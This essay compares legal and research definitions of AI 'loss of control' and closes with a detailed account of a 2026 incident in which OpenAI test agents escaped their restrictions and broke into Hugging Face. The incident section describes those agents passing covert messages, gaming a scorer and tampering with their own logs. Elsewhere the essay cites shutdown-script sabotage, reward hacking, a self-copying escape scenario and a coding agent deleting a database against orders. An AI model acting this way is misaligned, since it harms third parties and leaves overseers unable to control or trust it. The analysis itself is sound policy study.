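The European Code does almost the reverse. It uses the broad definition for the duty to assess, but makes reporting depend mainly on harm, and losing control of a model doesn't by itself trigger a reporting deadline. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

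It makes sense for regulators to use a narrower definition than companies do. An agency that received a report every time an AI agent disobeyed somebody would have too many to handle, whereas a company already testing its own model can examine many small failures with little extra effort. Small failures may also be evidence about large ones, although the company would need a bridging claim to explain how. The drawback of the narrower definition is that regulators may not hear about a serious failure that happened to hurt nobody.

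### One deleted database

In 2025 a coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. This incident is separate from Amazon's outage that December. Stix and colleagues, who use the case to compare definitions, say regaining control was simple. Suppose the agent ran on a model large enough for all three texts to apply.

| Question | EU Code | California's SB 53 | Senate bill |
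|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deletion fit the term? | Yes, on a literal reading | Unclear, with no definition | Yes |
| Does the term come with a harm condition? | No | Death or bodily injury, for incidents | Only in one of seven kinds |
| Would the developer have to report it? | Probably not | No | No reporting duty exists |

Under the European definition, the agent's users had lost the ability to reliably direct it, but there is no sign that they couldn't shut it down. Whether the definition covers this case depends on how its "or" is read. Somebody who has lost the ability to walk or talk can do neither, and if the Code uses "or" in the same way, people must lose all three abilities before the definition applies. Stix and colleagues assume that losing one is enough. The drafters probably meant that too, since a model that people can't shut down would be an obvious concern even if it usually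 did as they asked.

The Code also says that, in doubtful cases, signatories should interpret its list of risks in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that definition, a systemic risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. A single deleted database falls far short of this definition, but a model that ignored instructions in the same way at ten thousand companies might meet it.

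So the deletion fits the wording of the definition but isn't itself a systemic risk. It might still count as a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Some near misses oblige a company to review its safety framework. If the company that owned the database suffered serious damage to its property, the developer might have to file a report within fifteen days.

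In California, the deletion wouldn't be reportable even if it counted as a loss of control, because a loss of control must cause death or injury to be reportable, and Stix and colleagues mention neither. Nor do they suggest that it caused 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Disobeying a customer isn't enough under a separate heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That deception must also occur outside tests designed to elicit it and materially increase catastrophic risk.

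The Senate definition is the easiest to apply. The agent behaved contrary to its instructions, which is enough to meet the definition, and it probably also broke its operators' rules and exceeded its intended scope. The government's testers would try to find out how often the model did this sort of thing. The developer wouldn't owe a fine for the deletion.

### Apollo's comparison

Stix and colleagues applied only the European definition and the International AI Safety Report's to the deletion. They found that the European definition can cover events that already happen, including the deletion and AIs cheating to get high scores on tests. The international definition, which in 2025 required "no clear path to regaining control", can't cover the deletion even on its broadest interpretation. They thought it implausible that any AI system then on the market would meet that definition. Each group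 reached consensus after long consultations with many experts, but the two groups still settled on different definitions.

They are right about the wording, and the International AI Safety Report's 2026 revision doesn't change the result, since regaining control of the agent was hardly "extremely costly". But they compare only the definitions and don't apply the Code's rule for doubtful cases. That rule narrows the gap by directing companies towards harms large enough to affect the EU market, but it doesn't close it. If a model stopped obeying hospitals across Europe for three days and then worked normally again, this could count as a systemic risk under the Code, while the international definition would exclude it unless regaining control had been extremely costly.

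### An escape that hurts nobody

California's injury condition keeps minor events like the deletion out of the state's files, but it can also exclude more serious ones. Suppose a model copies its weights to rented servers and for a month evades every attempt to shut it down, without injuring anyone. This doesn't meet the condition, though almost everyone would call it a loss of control. SB 53 also lists stolen or leaked model weights as an incident, but only if somebody dies or gets hurt. The developer would have to report the escape only if the model had also deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, or if the incident fell under the heading for catastrophic harm. Under the European Code, a model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

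This gap became a public issue in 2026. OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law hadn't covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called that a mistake.

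Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill, copies much of California's list of incidents but drops the injury condition. Its entry is just "loss of control of such model", and the bill doesn't define the term. The month-long escape would count under this entry, which is an improvement, but the deleted database might count too, because the entry sets no minimum severity. California could leave the term undefined because its injury condition filtered out minor cases. Without that condition, a bill needs a definition, or regulators and companies will have to argue about one after each incident.

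### What a listing can prove

An advocate could misuse these texts by citing them as official recognition that an AI takeover is likely. Neither the European Code nor California's finding supports a claim about likelihood. The Code lists loss of control before anyone has estimated its probability, and companies must then make the estimate. California's finding is that there is "concern" that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities unless developers take care.

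No advocate appears to have published this argument in full, but some summaries slightly resemble it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that California's legislators were concerned that large models "have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, which presents a possibility as a fact and omits the condition about taking care. CircleID's *U.S. Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* gave AI systems "going rogue" as an example of what the Senate bill was meant to identify. This is accurate, but readers wouldn't guess from it that the bill also covers a chatbot that ignores a word limit. The press release from Senator Hawley's office (2025) instead presents the programme as a way to track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour. None of these describes takeover as likely, and the first two look like ordinary summarising.

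Stix and colleagues cite all three texts as evidence that policymakers are paying more attention to loss of control. This is fair, because listing loss of control does show attention to it. But when they mention California's list of incidents, they leave out its injury condition, which makes the duty sound wider than it is.

A skeptic could make the opposite mistake by citing the deleted database to argue that loss of control in European law means only a coding tool ignoring its instructions, and so is nothing to worry about. A category that includes minor events may also include serious ones, and the mildest case is little evidence of how bad the worst could be. No published example of this argument has turned up either, though Stix and colleagues expect false alarms to feed this kind of skepticism.

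The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and the state will publish its first summary only in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Skeptics may also wrongly take a lack of news by late 2026 as proof that no loss of control has been reported there. Even if the 2027 summary lists no incidents, it would show only that developers had reported no loss of control that killed or injured somebody.

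## Research definitions: a severity scale, an evidence review and a theory of control

Stix and colleagues used the deleted database to show that two official definitions disagree. They then proposed their own classification, which sorts events into three degrees by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and of the highest possible severity, such as human extinction.

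### How 130 works became 12 scenarios

The degrees came from a literature review. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in detail how AI might cause some outcome. They kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the European Code's and the US Senate bill's, which gave them 40 scenarios. They then dropped every scenario whose economic cost they couldn't estimate. Four of the remaining 12 end in extinction. The other eight include two engineered pandemics, a conflict between the United States and China, months of blackouts, and an AI that steals billions of dollars.

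Each of the 12 would cost at least $1.4 billion, a figure Stix and colleagues took from a US government assessment of national risks. They infer that "loss of control" doesn't cover less costly events or anything AI has done so far.

That inference is weak. They chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that have little reason to describe a deleted database. They also say that most of the works they reviewed don't use the term "loss of control". So the 12 scenarios are poor evidence of what anyone means by the term, though they are decent evidence of which disasters researchers describe in detail. Half of the 12 come from two publications.

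Stix and colleagues point out that the harm from extinction is unusually easy to quantify, so scenarios that end in it were more likely to make the final selection. Their selection therefore doesn't show that a third of loss-of-control scenarios end in extinction, and they don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

### Turning dollars into a score

To plot the scenarios on a graph, Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

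score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

They estimate that extinction would cost roughly $550 trillion, or 5.5 × 10^14 dollars, by averaging one figure based on valuing each life at $50,000 and another based on the world's total wealth. The base-10 logarithm of $550 trillion is about 14.74. The logarithm of the $1.4 billion threshold is about 9.15, so an event at the threshold scores 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or about 62. For a $30 billion event, the logarithm is about 10.48 and the score is about 71.

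| Event | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An agent buys a dozen eggs without permission | $31 | 10 |
| National risk threshold | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI copies itself, steals money and bribes people | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes a population more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Pandemic that kills a quarter to a third of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
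| Extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues cite the egg purchase as a real example of a deviation. A journalist had asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest eggs, but it bought them. The price comes from the headline of his article, and the score of 10 follows from the formula.

A logarithmic scale makes sense for plotting costs this far apart. On a linear scale with extinction at 100, the US–China conflict would score 1 and the threshold would be indistinguishable from zero. But the scores should not be read as amounts of harm, because extinction costs almost 390,000 times as much as an event at the threshold but scores only 1.6 times as high. The scale also makes rough guesses look precise. The cost estimate for an AI that paralyses American hospitals and ports runs from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, a twentyfold range that takes up about nine points.

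The threshold could easily have been lower. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion that the 2011 US assessment used for cyberattacks on data and adjusted it for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the assessment used $100 million, which scores 54. So if an AI caused a power cut that cost $200 million, Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation, although the US government would have counted a cyberattack with the same cost as a national-level event. Apollo's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* fairly describes the classification as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

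A footnote also gives $30 billion as the cost of the cheapest scenario on the graph, but the appendix lists two cheaper ones, at $3 billion and $6.32 billion. By the appendix's figures, the cheapest scenario costs only about twice the threshold rather than 20 times, so the supposed gap between deviations and the disasters in the literature nearly disappears.

### One estimate for two axes

The graph has axes for severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI and interrupt the harm it has started. Stix and colleagues reasoned that harm which is harder to stop lasts longer and so costs more. They therefore used the same cost estimate for both axes, so every scenario has the same score on each and the second axis adds no information.

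The scoring goes wrong with the email assistant, which gets a higher score for persistence than the thieving AI, 66 against 64, because anxiety is expensive to treat. The email assistant slowly makes people more anxious and distrustful through how it has them write to each other. It takes years for everyone to notice, but the software never resists anyone. The thieving AI runs hidden copies of itself on other computers and empties the bank accounts of people who try to stop it.

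This is a serious problem for anyone using the scale to separate the broad sense of loss of control from the narrow one, which depends on whether people can regain control. A harmless program that nobody could ever remove would score close to zero for persistence, while a trading blunder that cost $5 trillion in an afternoon, and that engineers fixed by evening, would score 86. It would be better to estimate, even crudely, how long people would need to stop each system.

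The scale would also miss human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues exclude because they consider it too uncertain. People living comfortably under machines that nobody could overrule would have lost control in the narrow sense, perhaps at no economic cost. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI could leave humanity permanently unable to determine its own future, and that extinction is the most likely form this would take. Stix and colleagues recorded his argument as an extinction scenario, which omits the other forms of disempowerment.

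### Whether a deviation is a degree of loss of control

Stix and colleagues call deviation a degree of loss of control, but then write that their framework doesn't really count it as loss of control. They argue that even the European definition, read in context, probably wasn't meant to cover such small events. In the rest of their report, "loss of control" means only the bounded and strict kinds.

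Because a first-degree burn is still a burn, readers will naturally take a first degree of loss of control to be a mild loss of control, and some already have. Bollinger and colleagues list deviation as one of three bands of loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* lists it as one of three degrees. Neither mentions that Stix and colleagues exclude it. It would have been clearer for Stix and colleagues to describe two degrees of loss of control and put deviations in a separate category of failures that fall short of it.

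Deviations are still worth recording. Stix and colleagues suggest that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. That could become a bridging claim, but they would have to say which deviations are warnings and why. An agent deleting a database because it misread an instruction is presumably a different kind of warning from an agent hiding the deletion.

The two remaining degrees also create a problem in Stix and colleagues' argument that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. They expect people to give advanced systems so much access that a single malfunction could cause a disaster. Those systems would have to run for their whole service lives without a serious fault to prevent this indefinitely, and no complex technology has done so.

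This argument is reasonable for bounded loss of control, which would include a $3 billion theft, but much weaker for extinction. Repeated risks add up, but how fast depends on their size. A 1% chance each year comes to about 63% over a century, while a chance of one in 100,000 each year comes to about 0.1%. Stix and colleagues give no probability for either degree and state one conclusion for both, so a reader could easily think they consider extinction close to inevitable. Their summary advises policymakers to keep the degrees apart, and they should have done so here.

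### Five levels of warning

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed a scale that looks similar but ranks something else. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and define loss of control as a "hypothetical state" in which a system's operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what it does. Their scale has a baseline of zero and five levels above it:

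- At Level 1, warning signs such as deception appear only in research.
- At Level 2, a few appear in products that people use, or several studies find the same sign.
- At Level 3, they form a consistent pattern across different products or uses.
- At Level 4, they are widespread, and there may be measurable harm or deliberate concealment.
- At Level 5, control has failed and the harm is large.

Levels 1 to 4 mostly describe how often warning signs appear and where. Level 2 therefore means a moderate amount of warning, and it can apply even if nobody has lost control of anything. Bollinger and colleagues obscure this when they present the levels as another measure of severity. An experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, shows the difference between warning signs and severity. The sabotage did no economic damage, so it falls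 outside Apollo's scale, but for Tkeshelashvili and colleagues it is exactly the kind of sign to watch for.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world is at, but they write that their seven warning signs have appeared in deployed products as well as experiments, which seems to rule out Levels 0 and 1. A newspaper could then report that AI loss of control had reached "Level 2 of 5", and readers would think people had lost two-fifths of their control. Some of the signs are also very ordinary. For example, one study they cite found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code, which is weak evidence that an operator will one day be unable to stop a system.

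### A broad definition and narrow evidence

In October 2026 Risto Uuk and five co-authors published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which evaluates the experimental evidence. They say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This is a broad definition, with no minimum for harm or duration. They accept that a system which takes every order literally would be dangerous, so developers have to let it interpret what people want. The more freedom it has to interpret, the harder it is to predict. By this reasoning, developers give up a little control over every system with some autonomy, which makes the definition broader than it first appears.

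They then examine only evidence about power-seeking, a system's tendency to gather resources and resist interference. They chose it because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely erratic. They say that an erratic system can also be out of control under their definition, and that they didn't assess that possibility.

They disclose the change of scope, so they don't equivocate. But their verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" makes sense only for the power-seeking kind. Developers already fail to predict what their systems do, so loss of control under the full definition would largely have happened already.

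### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and his co-authors drew up a list of eight properties that accounts of AI takeover treat as important, and found 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 assessments in all. Three raters scored each assessment on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the test really measures the property.
- Content validity is whether it covers all the important parts of the property.
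- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

For each kind, the raters chose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. With two or more scores of "reasonable" and no "insufficient", the property counted as highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what the study had found. With any other combination, it counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The raters then combined the results for each property and checked how the verdicts would change under stricter or more generous scoring.

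| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 and 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
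| Persuasion | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what is happening to it) | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
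| Strategic deception | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Of the 25 assessments, 20 found some evidence for a property, but the evidence was usually poor. In one study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goal. The models may have been trying to survive, or just solving the problem they were given. In a study of reward hacking, models trained on easier exploits went on to rewrite their own reward function, and further training didn't stop this completely. But they did it less than 1% of the time, after training that developers would be unlikely to give a real product.

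The verdict is a rating of how strong the evidence is, not a probability. A doctor with one blurred X-ray has weak evidence of a fracture whether or not the bone is broken. A clearer X-ray could make a fracture seem much more or much less likely.

The eight results less clearly support a verdict of "weakly plausible" for loss of control as a whole. Uuk and his co-authors don't combine them formally, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact. Their overall verdict reflects the best-supported properties, yet they also describe the properties as necessary contributors to loss of control. If a takeover needed all eight, the case for it could be no stronger than the case for the weakest, situational awareness, which they rated weakly implausible.

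However, the finding on situational awareness may also be the review's most outdated. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and its search for studies ended that August, more than a year before publication. By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report already said that models regularly recognised evaluation prompts as tests, which is one part of situational awareness.

Better experiments may not raise the scores for external validity, which were the weakest. None of the 25 assessments got more than "proceed with caution", and for the most dangerous properties a higher score may be impossible, because responsible researchers can't release a model to see whether it escapes. The weak evidence therefore supports neither skeptics nor advocates. Uuk and his co-authors write that the theoretical arguments for loss of control are "not disconfirmed" by their findings, but the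 same is true of many bad arguments that nobody has been able to test.

### How each side could misquote it

Uuk and his co-authors find loss of control weakly plausible, but they say this is "not a determination that loss-of-control risk is low". A skeptic could still write that after years of experiments, researchers find it only weakly plausible, and let readers take this to mean unlikely. Two studies of autonomous replication disagreed, and Uuk and his co-authors call it "speculative". A skeptic could quote that word alone and make it sound as if nobody has any evidence for it.

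An advocate could drop "weakly" and report that scientists find loss of control plausible. Quoting the broad definition beside the verdict would be even more misleading, because readers would think the 19 studies had tested whether developers can steer their systems at all. The advocate could also quote the advice to treat the findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling" as though the experiments had shown that the real risk was higher, when they had only failed to rule that out.

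Uuk and his co-authors could have prevented most of this confusion by describing the evidence instead of the event. "Experiments on power-seeking in AI systems up to mid-2025 mostly give positive but weak evidence" is longer than "loss of control is weakly plausible", but much harder to mistake for a forecast.

### Control as getting what one wants

Chin and colleagues object that writers on loss of control rarely say what control is. They define it as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, so it depends on what people want rather than on their power over machines. For example, a farmer who wants to eat but can't cook will go hungry even if his harvest is good. The goals must also take some effort to achieve, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise.

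They list four requirements for control. People must be able to set and change goals. They must be able to notice what is happening, decide what to do about it, and act. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. And the people and systems they rely on must pursue compatible goals.

Klarna, a payments company, ran short of capacity. It replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and answered routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. But service got much worse in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people.

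Whether Klarna lost control depends on the level being considered. It lost control over the quality of its service, but it kept control of the company because its managers noticed and reversed course. The answer can also depend on whose control is in question. If a delivery driver steals his cargo, he has achieved his goal, but his employer has lost control of the delivery.

The main advantage of this definition is that it covers cases where people lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. If judges could no longer tell which evidence was real, they would have lost control of their main task, even though no AI was running the court. The definition also easily covers passive loss, which the other two papers mostly leave out. It allows for the opposite case too, where people can't direct an AI system but still reliably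 get what they care about.

### Headlines about a very old problem

Under such a broad definition, "loss of control" becomes extremely common. Chin and colleagues conclude that such losses have long been possible, but qualify this with the words "as we define them". Their examples include the racing driver Ayrton Senna's 1994 crash, in which his steering column broke and AI played no part, and an Air Canada chatbot that cost the airline some money by giving discounts against company policy.

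A newspaper that left out "as we define them" could report that AI loss of control has been happening for years. That would be close to what Chin and colleagues wrote, but most readers would imagine something far worse than a discount. Chin and colleagues don't equivocate, since they keep to one definition. But someone else could make a more alarming claim about loss of control and retreat to their conclusion when challenged.

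The definition also changes which evidence matters. If any missed goal counted as a broad failure in Ruth and Tom's calculation, the chance of a broad failure would already be 100%. More cases like Klarna's couldn't raise it, so the whole argument would be about the chance that a failure becomes permanent.

Chin and colleagues give reasons to worry about the second number, including the gradual build-up of small, sensible delegations and organisations' increasing reliance on the same few models. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for connecting business software to language models. Mistakes tend to be scattered when many people make decisions separately, but if they all hand those decisions to similar models, the mistakes may happen together, much as one blight can ruin a country that grows a single crop.

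This is a proper bridging claim, because it explains how small failures could become a large one. But it explains large failures better than permanent ones, because it's easy to notice when the same system fails everywhere at once. The market share is also only loosely related to the claim, because companies can buy access to a model without letting it decide anything important.

The definition is also hard to apply to humanity as a whole, because people can't lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues admit that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Their best example of humanity being in control is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it began to recover. This gives advocates a specific claim to show, that AI has left people unable to do something like this again.

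### The same cases under three definitions

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Uuk and his co-authors | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database against instructions | A deviation, so not loss of control | Fits the definition, but the review covers it only if the agent was seeking power | The company lost control at a low level |
| A model evades shutdown for a month and harms nobody | A deviation by cost, though it is hard to contain | Fits the definition and is the kind of event the review is about | The developer lost control and humanity didn't |
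| A government can never again manage without software that obeys its developers | Left out, as disempowerment | Doesn't fit, because developers can still steer the software | The government lost control, perhaps for good |

The month-long escape is the most awkward case for Stix and colleagues. Their formula classes it as a deviation, like the deleted database, because it does so little damage, but they also describe deviations as easy to contain, which this escape is not. The dependent government is awkward for Uuk and his co-authors because their definition covers only whether developers can steer a system, and here its users have lost control.

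## The UN panel's definition and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to find out. The incident was more serious than the deleted database but less serious than the hypothetical month-long escape. A United Nations panel's report on the incident defined loss of control in the broad sense. Two days later, the panel's co-chair warned the Security Council about loss of control without defining it.

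### What the agents did

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May and June for research models that OpenAI didn't plan to release. In many of the training tasks, OpenAI had turned off internet access and intended each agent to work alone. The agents got around both restrictions. On 12 May one agent left a note for others in an internal OpenAI service meant for another purpose, and two weeks later one reached the internet. By early July the agents were so active that the service stopped working. OpenAI's security team repaired it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

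The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve an answer called a flag. OpenAI ran them to measure how well its models could hack, so it left out some of the safeguards in its public products. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another.

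Agents that were stuck began to look outside for help. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Most of the agents already had their flags when they attacked Hugging Face. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded from the transcripts that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept flags they had got by cheating (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions. None of this was necessary, because OpenAI's version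 of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag.

About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Others stayed out, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July started an investigation, which traced the intrusion to OpenAI's own agents a day later. OpenAI began stopping the tests, but it shut down the research models only on 23 July and found a last one still running on 29 July, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. By then, 64 days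 had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw something wrong.

### The warnings of August and September

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and used "loss of control" only for things that could still happen. It wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that "could allow for real loss of control", and later in the same statement that today's models already make "loss-of-control incidents" possible. It defined neither phrase. The word "real" suggests that the events of July were something less, which is also a more favorable description for OpenAI. Under a broad definition, OpenAI could have said that it had already lost control, so it wasn't using the term to make the incident sound worse.

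On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went much further, saying that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Associated Press, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive*, 2026). He also wanted the industry to slow down. His colleague Evan Hubinger warned of extinction the same month.

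Some of OpenAI's agents had also described themselves as a swarm, so the incident makes Amodei's warning easier to imagine. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents often got in each other's way, and one complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause. Taking over the internet would also require keeping control while many people tried to take it back, whereas OpenAI was able to stop these agents.

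Still, Amodei's warning doesn't depend on a double meaning. He named an event, a period and a condition, and critics can dispute each of them. The warning will be hard to disprove, because he spoke of what agents might be able to do, and he could still be right about that even if no such event had happened on the internet by September 2027.

The Associated Press described the wider debate as being about whether AI could "escape human control and ultimately threaten humanity's survival". The quotation combines two very different claims. OpenAI's agents had already temporarily escaped human control in the broad sense, so a reader who remembered the July incident might take the first claim as settled and assume that a threat to humanity's survival would follow.

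### The panel's definition

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. On 21 September 2026, the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the brief's definition, under which people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it.

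This is the broad sense, in words close to the European Code's, and it sets no minimum for harm or duration.

The incident meets this definition. OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents, since they did things far outside their tasks. It couldn't reliably constrain them either, since they were back within days after it repaired the service they were misusing. It is less clear whether OpenAI could stop them, because it didn't try to stop them all until after the alert on 19 July, and then it succeeded. But, as with the European Code, one inability is presumably enough.

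Under the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, the incident appears not to count, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, but it did this mostly to prevent a repeat, not to regain control. The February report would have treated the July events as a problem of reliability. IST, the institute behind the five-level warning scale, lists them as an "indication", its term for documented evidence that a warning sign is occurring in practice.

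Two assessments with the same chair, published less than eight months apart, would classify the same event differently. In February the experts wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and in September the UN panel published a definition that an incident in July had already met. Someone who read both could easily conclude that the danger had arrived in between. Agents had become more capable, but much of the apparent change comes from the difference in definitions. No loss of control had happened by either date under the narrow definition, while under the broad one it had happened by the time of Amazon's outage in December 2025.

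The panel's wording also doesn't specify who the "humans" are. OpenAI's staff did not know what their agents were doing at Hugging Face while Hugging Face's staff were removing them. Humans therefore lost control for that week if the word means the developer, but kept some control if it means anyone.

### Keeping the incident apart from the forecast

The panel uses the word "severe" to distinguish anything worse from the July incident. In the press release, it says that the brief separates what the incident shows from "possible future trajectories" and doesn't predict severe loss of control. On its web page, the panel adds that it did not estimate the probability or timing of such an event.

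The brief also does not treat this uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable". This caveat is useful because it means skeptics can't fairly cite the lack of a takeover forecast as good news, just as advocates can't fairly cite the brief as making one.

The brief is equally cautious about the worst outcomes. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief as saying that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

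But the panel sometimes omits the word "severe" where it needs it. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) quotes the brief as saying that "the probability of loss of control events remains uncertain", but that "the severity of these events" means managing the risk deserves far more attention and money. By the panel's own definition, the first part is wrong, because a loss of control had just happened and so such events were known to occur. The second part doesn't fit either, because the definition has no minimum severity and covers an agent that ignores instructions for ten minutes. The sentence makes sense only if "loss of control events" means the severe ones.

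This is a slip in vocabulary. In that sentence, the panel argues that a very bad event may deserve attention even if nobody knows how likely it is, and it doesn't use the July incident as evidence. Critics may reject this argument, as Richards and his co-authors did by comparing it to Pascal's wager, but it doesn't depend on using a word in two senses.

Elsewhere the panel claims less than its definition would allow. It calls the incident one of the clearest warnings yet of "one possible route to loss of human control", which suggests that loss of control has not happened. If the panel had wanted to alarm people, it could have said that humans lost control of AI in July, which would have been true under its own definition.

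### The bridging claim and its evidence

The panel gives a reason why the July incident should make people worry about something worse. Training can give agents goals that conflict with what their developers want, and greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and hide what they do. The same mechanisms could lead to more serious failures as agents improve, so the panel concludes that stopping the agents this time doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

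The panel used both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research as evidence. Some of OpenAI's findings support the claim directly. During one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the rate of complex cheating rose, and training then reinforced it. Serious cases of unauthorized communication also rose. Some agents took bigger risks the longer they reasoned about a problem.

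For Ruth and Tom's calculation, the incident matters mainly if it raises the chance that a failure of control, once it happens, becomes permanent. Some details should raise that chance. OpenAI's staff had noticed odd behaviour in May without understanding what it meant, and the agents recovered from the July repair within days.

Other details point the other way. The agents hid their cheating from an automatic scorer, which is different from hiding it from people who might switch them off, although falsified records would mislead people too. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt by the agents to prevent their shutdown. The agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but OpenAI doesn't report that the model copied itself there, so the company could apparently end the episode by stopping its own computers.

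Ordinary safeguards might also have prevented most of it. When OpenAI later gave the models the instructions and software they have in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These findings deserve some caution because OpenAI was checking itself with hindsight. They also concern agents as capable as those of July, while the panel's claim is about later ones.

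The bridging claim is therefore reasonably well supported as a reason to expect failures that are harder to notice and stop, but it doesn't explain why any of them would be irreversible. For a failure to be irreversible, an agent would have to keep running somewhere its developer couldn't reach and withstand everyone else's attempts to remove it.

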